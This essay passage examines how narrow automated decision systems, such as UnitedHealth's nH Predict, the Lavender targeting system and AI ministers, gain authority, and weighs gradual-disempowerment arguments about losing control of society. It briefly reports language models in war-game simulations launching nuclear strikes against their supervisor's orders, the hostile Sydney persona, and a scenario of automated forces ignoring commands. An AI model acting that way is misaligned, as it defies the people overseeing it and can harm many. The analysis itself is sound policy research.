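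Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge concluded that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

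STAT found that naviHealth gave its staff a strong reason to follow the tool, although insurers maintain that medical staff make the final decisions. The company told case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days and later narrowed this to 1 per cent, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). For a prediction of 16.6 days, 3 per cent is about 12 hours and 1 per cent about four. The target applied to stays overall, so a manager who gave one patient an extra week would have to make up for it with shorter stays for other patients. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* reports that employees who did not comply risked dismissal.

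UnitedHealth disputes this account. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool is only a guide to the help a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

Nobody has published an error rate for nH Predict. The best official figures concern a different decision, whether to approve a patient's admission to a skilled nursing facility. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), the US health department's inspector general examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. The insurers denied 12 per cent of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. They reversed 97 per cent of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued.

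Out of every 1,000 requests, then, the insurers denied 120. About 22 of these denials were appealed and about 21 of the appeals succeeded, leaving about 98 denials unchallenged. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 per cent of all denials were wrong. The true share could be far higher, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 95 per cent success rate on appeal is not a safe estimate for all denials. The widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" has the same problem. As Potter explains, the figure comes from a lawsuit and refers to the share of challenged denials that were reversed, while the complaint alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

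The tool's influence is also difficult to separate from the company's. *Refusal of Recovery* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4 per cent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 per cent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. The company told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. It has also given evidence in court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation. Two senators wrote in a July 2026 letter that UnitedHealthcare had denied 66 per cent of requests for that care, compared with an average of 41 per cent at 16 smaller insurers (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). An insurer that wants to spend less can therefore deny many requests without the tool.

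### The lawsuits over nH Predict

Two proposed class actions may establish who actually made the decisions. In one, the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old patient, and others sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them but let the contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether the company kept a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court will have to examine who actually made them, though only as a matter of contract.

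In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it developed nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care. The company did not have to disclose the source code or data. In August the parties were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

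The other suit is against Humana, which also used nH Predict. The court let part of it proceed in August 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Humana disciplined and fired employees who departed from the tool's output, and that patients who won an appeal soon received another denial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). They also allege that Humana paid claims late in the appeals process so that the highest review body would never examine the tool. The court had to assume these allegations were true for its ruling and has not decided whether they are. Humana's response on whether the case can be a class action is due on January 13, 2027, under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026).

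Regulators have acted faster than the courts, but have not done much. Since 2024, a rule from the federal agency that runs Medicare has restricted how these insurers may use predictive tools for some coverage decisions, as KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes. Critics quoted in *AI-Generated Denials*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, think the rule leaves too many questions open.

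### Military systems that recommend targets

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defence contractors have built software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill-chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The US Defense Department's plan for connecting its forces has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is mainly meant to help with the second, by analysing incoming information so that commanders can decide sooner. Commanders keep formal authority. A Pentagon directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not specify how long they must spend on each target.

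Official documents contain little about how well this works. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still recommending that the department develop a framework for measuring progress towards its plan. Fujimoto and Benz also review simulations in which language models played national leaders. All five models in one study tended to escalate conflicts, and some models in a later study launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's orders. These were general models in war games, so the results are a reason for caution about future systems but do not show the error rate of any targeting tool in use.

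The clearest figures come from journalists and are disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army knew from a sample check that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong. They also said officers often spent around 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The Israeli military replied that the system is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently check every target.

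If the officers' account is right, speed was the main reason the recommendations became binding. Time pressure can arise even when a system works well. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 soldiers using the American Maven system could match the output of a targeting staff of about 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Each soldier would then be responsible for about a hundred times as many targets, and would have far less time for each unless the software handled most of the targeting tasks.

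In the welfare cases, a government can refund a wrongly collected debt, but it cannot reverse a mistaken strike. Checks therefore have to work before the attack, when the evidence is secret and the person on the list has no way to object.

### An AI adviser in the Emirates and an AI minister in Albania

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would analyse decisions as ministers discussed them and give technical advice, and it would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. As an adviser it has no formal authority.

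Outsiders can't tell whether the system has real authority, because cabinet discussions are confidential. They would need to know how often ministers changed their minds after receiving its analysis and how often they rejected it. The announcement establishes that the system has a role, but it is not evidence that the system has influenced a decision, and it gives no basis for estimating an error rate.

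In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant, as a minister who would rid public tenders of corruption. He said decisions about tenders would pass to Diella step by step. But the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so the legal authority stayed with an elected politician. The opposition called even this unconstitutional.

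Diella's documented work before the appointment was much more modest. Since January 2025 it had helped people use e-Albania, the government's public services website, and obtain official documents there. Awarding contracts is a different kind of task because Diella would have to compare bids that companies have a strong incentive to manipulate. In October 2025 Rama announced another plan, joking that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants for his party's members of parliament.

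In December 2025 a court placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest, on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case concerns officials' conduct, not Diella's output. But an AI minister can't remove corruption from procurement if corrupt people can choose its data, write its instructions or decide which tenders it receives.

Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, and the United Arab Emirates has given one an advisory seat in its cabinet. Neither is known to have anything like the power of Robodebt, an automated Australian welfare system that had no official title but created debts for hundreds of thousands of people.

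### The pressures that recur

Targets most directly turned advice into instructions at naviHealth, where staff had to match the predictions. Targets can also work through budgets. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that CVS, another Medicare Advantage insurer, dropped a plan to require fewer prior approvals because the lost savings would be "too large to move forward". In both cases, managers had decided what result they wanted before anyone looked at an individual patient.

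Lack of time has a similar effect. Potter recounts a lawsuit alleging that the insurer Cigna's system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. In UnitedHealthcare's tests, a tool that points reviewers to evidence in a patient's file cut six to ten minutes from each review. Saving time doesn't necessarily make decisions worse. When the company tested another model that sorted requests, reviewers worked faster and denied more. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, the extra denials were due to evidence that people had previously missed. That may be correct, but an outsider would want to know how many of the extra denials were upheld on appeal.

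Appealing takes time and effort, often when patients and benefit recipients have the least to spare. Robodebt recipients had to find payslips from several years earlier, and a patient who appeals against a discharge may have to pay for care while waiting. Few people appeal, so the organisation rarely faces consequences for its mistakes. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct weak denials early, or to concentrate its denials on people unlikely to appeal.

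Employees are also more likely to be blamed for letting a patient stay too long than for sending one home too early. A case manager who allows a longer stay than predicted misses a target at once. If the patient goes home too early, the harm occurs elsewhere and may never be traced to the decision. CVS used the term "Mistake" approvals for those it thought it should have denied, and in its tests they were ten times as common for nursing and rehabilitation stays as for hospital admissions. Fear of dismissal is enough reason for an employee to follow the software, though automation bias could add to the pressure.

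None of these pressures depends on how advanced the software is. Robodebt used division, the Dutch model learned from data, and nH Predict compares patients with millions of others. Machine learning made the Dutch case harder to contest because reviewers could not see why the model flagged someone. Robodebt's method was simple enough for a tribunal to understand and reject, but officials kept using it.

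### Which checks worked, and how long they took

| System | Start | What stopped or limited it | Time from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk model | April 2013 | The tax authority stopped using it in July 2020, amid pressure from the press and parliament | 7 years |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | The government ended averaging in November 2019, as it was losing in the Federal Court | Over 4 years |
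| nH Predict at UnitedHealthcare | July 2019 | Federal limits since 2024; no trial before December 2027 | Over 4 years to the first limits, over 8 to a trial |

Individual appeals often succeeded but did little to change the systems. If a faulty rule produces 100,000 wrong decisions and 1 per cent of the people affected appeal, a perfect appeals body corrects 1,000 decisions and leaves 99,000 in place. An organisation can also keep using the rule by conceding to anyone who contests a decision persistently enough. Australia's department accepted its losses at the tribunal without changing the scheme, and Humana's opponents similarly accuse it of paying claims to keep its system in use.

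The checks that worked dealt with many cases at once. Journalists in the Netherlands and the United States found the pattern in separate complaints. The Federal Court's ruling on Robodebt applied to the method itself. Legislators could demand documents that no patient or parent could have obtained, and the Senate subcommittee reviewed more than 280,000 pages from three insurers. The checks also depended on one another. STAT's reporting preceded the Senate inquiry, and the Minnesota judge cited the inquiry's findings when ordering UnitedHealth to disclose more.

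Courts did not always side with the people affected. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. Exposure did not guarantee reform either. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9 per cent of requests for skilled nursing care in June 2024, slightly more than in 2022.

### Systems that improved decisions

These cases are not a fair sample of decision systems. Governments hold royal commissions to investigate failures, so the famous examples would be failures even if most systems did more good than harm. Other failures may never have become scandals because the victims were few, poor or unaware that software was involved. The cases show that narrow systems can gain harmful authority, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

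Breast cancer screening in Sweden is an example of the opposite outcome. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, AI sorted one group's mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk, whereas in ordinary screening two radiologists read every image. Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI-supported group, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

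The software gained some authority here because it decided how much attention each image received. But radiologists still chose which women to call back, and the researchers compared the results with those of a group screened in the usual way. The tax authority and the Australian department began using their systems on the public without such a comparison, which might have exposed the faults within months.

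Welfare staff can also catch a system's mistakes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a score to help its staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the program show some wrong scores, and in 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied how the staff had reacted. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. Unlike the Dutch reviewers, they had other useful information, including what the caller had told them about the child. The county also did not require their decisions to match the score to within 1 per cent, so they were free to act on that information.

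## Whether narrow systems alone could cost people control of society

The welfare and insurance systems described above each took over one kind of decision, and courts, journalists or legislators could eventually step in. People would lose control over society as a whole only if those checks failed too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could cause this without any machine seizing power. They expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state slowly, and perhaps permanently, as AI takes over work that only people can do today. But they have in mind AI that could replace people at nearly everything, so only parts of their argument apply to a society with just narrow tools.

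### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system "aligned" if it broadly rewards and produces what people want. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
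3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will make it easier to collect those rewards.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

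Most of the argument rests on the influence people have without trying. Using data from 2024, Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of US GDP and labour's share of GDP at around 60 per cent. People therefore do much of the work in the economy and buy most of what it produces. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and the buyer can usually pay because they have a job too. If machines did all the work, wages would disappear and companies would have less reason to supply what people want.

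People could lose influence over society without anyone intending it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen. A financial firm prospers because its AI trades better than people do, so its competitors buy similar systems. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI's advice and the share price plummets. Officials realise that they don't understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but is very uncertain how likely it is.

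The outcome could be more or less severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be rich and comfortable but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

### Whether narrow tools would make workers unnecessary

The economic part of the argument is much weaker without general AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that earlier machines either made workers more efficient or automated narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and that people then moved into more complex work. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sums to do, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are worried about AI that can work that out as well as do the sums.

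Wages can remain a large share of a service's cost until tools take over the last few tasks. Suppose a service consists of ten tasks, each of which takes a person one hour at a wage of $20. The service costs $200, all of it wages. Narrow tools then take over nine of the tasks at $1 each. The service now costs $29, of which $20, or 69 per cent, is wages. If a tool takes over the tenth task too, also for $1, the cost falls to $10 and wages fall to zero.

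The people who did the other nine tasks still need work. They can find it if customers buy much more of the cheaper service, or if other industries have tasks that no tool can do. If narrow tools can do nearly every task in every industry, these workers won't find jobs, and competition for the jobs that remain will push wages down.

Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the machines can do everything. A ban on general AI might keep a society in the period when wages rise, but only if it left people with more than a handful of tasks. The model does not show how many a real economy would need.

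The economic claim therefore requires either general AI or a set of narrow tools broad enough to approach patchwork AGI, and such a set would be slow to build under a ban.

### States that hand over decisions but still need people

Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state to today's "rentier states", which live largely off income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies might do the same. With only narrow tools, however, most people would still have jobs and pay most of the taxes, so the government would still have this reason to serve them.

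A government could reduce its need for police and soldiers by using narrow systems to recognise faces, track phones and steer drones. Suppose an order to fire on protesters requires 100 commanders to cooperate, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If machines reduce the number of commanders to ten, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative because real commanders influence each other, but reducing the number of people needed to carry out an order also reduces the number who can block it by refusing.

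Handing over civilian decisions requires even less. A ministry can let software decide who gets a benefit or whom inspectors visit while still depending on all its taxpayers. The Dutch and Australian governments did this until public pressure and the courts forced them to stop. But a state's dependence on its population does not protect everyone equally. Most people on benefits pay little income tax and have no job to strike from, and they were the people Australia's Robodebt harmed. If narrow tools weaken people's control over the state, those whose work and taxes the state needs least will probably lose their influence first.

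Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to draft and interpret laws, until citizens can no longer follow the law without AI's help. A strict ban on general AI would prevent this, because drafting and interpreting laws takes a system that can read and write about almost any subject. A society that banned only more advanced AI and kept today's general assistants would still face the problem.

### What narrow tools can do to culture

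Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as ideas and habits that compete to spread. An idea that badly harms the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a culture can become. They fear this limit would no longer apply if AI systems could create, pass on and consume culture without people.

Narrow tools don't remove the limit, because culture still depends on people. A recommendation program writes no songs and holds no beliefs, but it affects which ones spread, and can do so for millions of people at once. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies have already made content more addictive with such programs and with A/B testing, which compares versions on users to find the one that works best. If the programs improve faster than people learn to resist them, the public could lose some of its influence over culture without any general AI.

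The stranger possibilities do require general models. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted so many of its conversations that Sydney ended up in the training data for later models, and people found that even other companies' models could easily be prompted to behave like it. A persona can't spread this way through weather models or credit-scoring models.

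### What remains of the argument

The claim that AI makes bad incentives worse applies fully to narrow tools. A program that optimizes one fixed measure suits a company that wants to exploit that measure, as naviHealth did when it made staff match patients' stays to the lengths its program predicted.

The claim that problems spread between social systems also holds without AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence government policy and culture. They add that using one system to repair another can backfire. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, those people depend on the state, but the state no longer depends on their taxes. This problem would be much smaller with narrow tools, as long as most people kept their wages.

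Absolute disempowerment seems very unlikely without general AI, because people would still do essential work and could threaten to stop. Relative disempowerment is more plausible. People could live fairly comfortably but have little say over some of their institutions.

People have to choose a narrow tool's objective, maintain the tool and update it. The companies and officials who do this would probably gain most of the control that the public lost, and they might use it badly even if every tool worked exactly as they intended.

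### Christiano on goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a similar slow failure. It begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would help create the society he wants, because he has no quick way to test the answer.

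Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that society increasingly pursues whatever it can measure. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police would reduce complaints by suppressing them. People could correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually the system would become too complex for them to understand, and they would need AI to correct it as well.

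A narrow tool can already cause a small version of this. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60 per cent of them, so the police record 600. If the police prevent 100 burglaries, the recorded number falls to 540. It also falls to 540 if they make the reporting form so tedious that only 54 per cent of victims complete it. A program that looks for the cheapest way to reduce recorded burglaries may well recommend the tedious form. The city could find out whether burglaries had really fallen by asking a random sample of households whether they had been burgled.

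Some readers took Christiano to be writing about narrow AI. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes his subject as special-purpose AI, and Richard Ngo discussed the same reading in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*. Christiano replied that he had not meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. Ngo asked whether the slow failure also mainly involved systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals, and Christiano said yes.

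Christiano worries little about simpler systems, as his comments on Facebook's newsfeed show. Ngo suggested that the newsfeed steers the future, in a weak sense, towards political polarisation. Christiano compared this to a toaster steering the world towards more toast, since a better newsfeed would not necessarily produce more polarisation. He thought A/B testing came closer to steering the future, because a company that ran it on more users and over longer periods would push society towards whatever the company was selecting for.

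Christiano's full account therefore depends on AI with a broad understanding of the world, which a strict ban would rule out. A weaker version, in which people use narrow tools to pursue poor measures of success, does not require such AI. Ngo objected that organisations benefit from chasing a measure only if others judge them by it. For example, a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximises sustainable growth. Christiano answered that companies can correct for this risk because making money and surviving are also measurable goals.

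If both are right, public offices are at greater risk than companies. A police force doesn't go bankrupt when its statistics are misleading, and the politicians who fund it may see little besides those statistics. But Ngo doubts that politicians are under much pressure to pursue measurable goals, since they ignore most of what economists recommend for raising GDP.

### Kasirzadeh on damage that accumulates

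In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden AI catastrophe with one that builds up from many smaller harms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario as manipulation by AI assistants and agents, threats to security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. In that scenario, the harms together weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

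Suppose a serious crisis occurs once a decade, and a healthy society has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in each. Its chance of collapsing within 50 years is then about 5 per cent. If accumulated damage raises the risk to 10 per cent per crisis, the chance over 50 years rises to about 41 per cent, even though the crises are no more frequent or severe.

Kasirzadeh's account depends less on general AI than the other two accounts do. Narrow systems can carry out surveillance and destabilise markets. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon with a model that is powerful only in biology. Among the harms Kasirzadeh lists, manipulation by AI assistants depends most on general models.

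But her scenario ends in collapse, so it is weaker evidence that a society could keep functioning after people lost control of it. Transformer holds that loss of control requires AGI. That is probably true of an AI system escaping its operators, but people can lose control of institutions without any machine gaining it, as Newtown did with Hall Lane.

### The objection that people would fight back

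Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, leave out most of politics. Their accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe almost unopposed. Yet people have often organised against new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.

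Resistance to AI has also begun. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and strikes in creative industries, including one in 2023 in which American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI, and radicals who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it. He expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ, so a loss of control everywhere at once is less likely.

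Kulveit and colleagues expect a government with advanced AI to be able to predict protests and stop them early. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be poorly directed and that countries which slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Both arguments are weaker if AI stays narrow, because a government would have cruder tools and would still need many people to run the country. A country that limited its use of narrow tools would also probably give up less than one that gave up general AI.

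Jedlička's history does not show that resistance succeeds, as he partly acknowledges. The direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that the gradual path could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who propose countermeasures such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight, and think people can still intervene. But they treat resistance mostly as something for governments to suppress, and he is right that this leaves out many possible outcomes.

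The scenario supports Jedlička in one respect. A society that withholds general AI must already have organised against a powerful technology and won. Jedlička calls this kind of turning point a "social singularity", in which people's expectations about advanced AI change politics enough to redirect the technology. It would be strange if the same people then accepted whatever narrow tools did to them.

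They might still be less alert. Many would have supported the ban because they feared superintelligence, and would see narrow tools as the safe alternative. People can also organise more easily against a factory that dismisses its workers than against a formula that slightly changes thousands of separate decisions. Robodebt lasted for years even though many of its victims knew their debts were wrong.

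### The view that AI is a normal technology

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. They reject the idea that superintelligence would simply remove this limit. Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species.

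Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI in many ways besides approving each decision. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, and limits on what each system may access. These methods suit narrow tools particularly well, because an engineer who knows that a program should only order hospital supplies can block it from doing anything else.

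A ban on general AI would also remove much of the case against the view that AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, stresses the tremendous changes that superintelligent AI may bring. If nobody builds superintelligence, comparisons with electricity and the internet become more convincing.

A slow change can still end in a loss of control, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Extra time helps only if institutions use it to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues say that institutions need serious reforms, and that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" does not mean predictable, citing the unpredictable effects of cars and social media on society. Cars spread over decades, and people chose them freely at nearly every step, yet many towns are now built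 so that residents can hardly manage without one.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not support the ban itself. They prefer resilience because they think keeping technology out of people's hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. The same concern applies to narrow tools. If only a few licensed companies could supply courts and hospitals with software, one faulty update could affect them all, and governments would find it hard to change supplier.

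### How dependence makes the loss hard to reverse

People keep control of a decision they delegate if they can take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. They point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and physical ability to switch a system off, but find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

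Suppose a benefits agency has 500 clerks who each decide 2,000 claims a year, or a million in total. It buys a program that decides the claims and keeps only 50 clerks. Some years later the minister learns that the program is treating some families unfairly. If she switches it off, the clerks can handle 100,000 claims a year and the other 900,000 will have to wait. She still has the right to stop the program, but she is much less likely to use it than she was on the program's first day.

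The cost of switching off also determines how much harm a government will tolerate. If returning to human clerks costs $1.2 billion and the minister expects to stay in office for 48 months, on cost alone she will tolerate up to $25 million of harm a month. If greater dependence raises the cost to $12 billion, she will tolerate up to $250 million a month.

Even if she switches the program off, other agencies may already have acted on its results. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping one component from stopping the whole process it belongs to. To stop the process, people have to notice the problem, find its source, have the authority to act and isolate the right systems. They also need a fallback without the same fault, and a second program from the same supplier might well have it too.

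People can come to depend on a tool before it is ready. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills they think machines will soon replace. If students avoid radiology because they expect AI to take it over, hospitals will run short of radiologists and have to rely on AI whether or not it is good enough. This adds to the loss of skill among people who already use such tools.

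Technical standards can also be hard to abandon, as Jedlička shows with railway history. The Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of British tracks and constrained later building. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible gauges, and the Union's victory in the Civil War did much to establish a single standard. Early choices about AI systems could last as long, although the American case shows that political upheaval can overturn an entrenched standard.

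Narrow tools would rarely make a loss of control strictly permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a society's failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that it never will. As long as people still work and somebody understands how the tools operate, an agency can train new clerks, even if that takes years. Recovery is harder where no number of people could replace the software, such as on a power grid that needs adjusting many times a second. The realistic fallback there is a simpler program that engineers fully understand. Recovery would be hardest if a government had used narrow tools to suppress the people who might demand it.

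Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. The equivalent with narrow tools would be an order that everyone was willing to obey but nobody could carry out without the software.

People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on a precaution against losing control of society to narrow systems. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), people who see AI as a normal technology and people who expect superintelligence within years agree that AI should not control critical systems autonomously.

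### Signs that would tell drift from ordinary delegation

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. Most of these figures measure how much a society uses AI. They can't by themselves distinguish useful help from a loss of influence, and Kulveit and colleagues list how to do so as an open research question. For narrow tools, it is more informative to check whether people can still correct or replace the tools. A hospital may use software for every scan and still be able to do both.

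| What to observe | Ordinary delegation | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| A planned week without the system | The service slows down but continues | The service stops, or managers refuse to try |
| A new government with different priorities | The system's recommendations change within months | The old objective stays because nobody is able to change it |
| The official target and an independent measure | They improve together | Only the official target improves |
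| Knowledge of how the system works | Public officials have their own experts | Only the supplier understands it |
| A proven fault | The agency corrects every affected case | The agency pays those who complain and changes nothing |
| Staff who can do the work by hand | Enough for a basic service, with new people in training | Fewer every year, with nobody in training |
| Where the state gets its money | Mostly from people's work and spending | Increasingly from a few companies that own the systems |

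Any of these signs can mislead in a single case. Recommendations may stay the same after an election because the new government agrees with the old one, and a supplier may know the most about a system because the system is new. A trend across many institutions over several years would be much stronger evidence. The state's sources of revenue would probably change last, because most people would keep their jobs with narrow tools.

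The planned week without the system is the most direct test, but also the most expensive. An agency could reduce the cost by testing one region at a time in a quiet month, with extra staff on call. It should also record how long the work took and how many mistakes the staff made, so that it can compare the results with the next test and see whether staff are losing the ability to work without the software.

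## Whether a society could last without general AI

Even if a ban on general AI held for several decades and people kept enough control over their narrow tools to correct them, the society would still have to deal with slowing growth, ageing populations, wars and engineered diseases without whatever help general AI might have given. Some people think it would fail. If they are right, the arrangement might be stable, but it would not be sustainable.

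### The claim that people need general AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once described the choice as one between making AGI go well and waiting for the asteroid to hit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) says AGI could help people with almost any cognitive task. Because the benefits would be so great, the company considers it neither possible nor desirable to stop development forever.

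Altman's asteroid argument is weak if taken literally. Toby Ord estimates the chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million. Altman presumably meant that some disaster will eventually come that people could not prevent by themselves.

In his 2023 review of the pause debate, Scott Alexander wrote that he expected a future without AI to be "short and grim". He thought the most likely outcome was that people would kill themselves with synthetic biology. If that didn't happen, he expected economic stagnation, falling birth rates and rising totalitarianism to gradually weaken institutions over a few generations. He put the chance of death or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50 per cent, and the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent.

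Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, thinks this is far too gloomy. He imagines telling somebody in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. That person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, regulation made new plants too expensive, and other industries kept the economy growing. Heninger expects a ban on AI to have a similar result, stopping one field while the rest of society gets by.

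His example is slightly oversimplified, because reactors ordered before 1978 kept opening for years. Coal and gas also replaced the missing nuclear power, and they polluted the air more than reactors would have. But the example still shows that a rich country can do without a technology that people once considered the future, provided it has a substitute. Without general AI, the substitutes would be narrow tools and human researchers.

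Heninger also argues that governments can prevent an invention more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. This argument was more encouraging in 2023 than it is now, when much of the knowledge needed for general AI already exists. That knowledge makes a ban harder to maintain, but it doesn't affect how well people would live under one.

### Growth, population and other catastrophes

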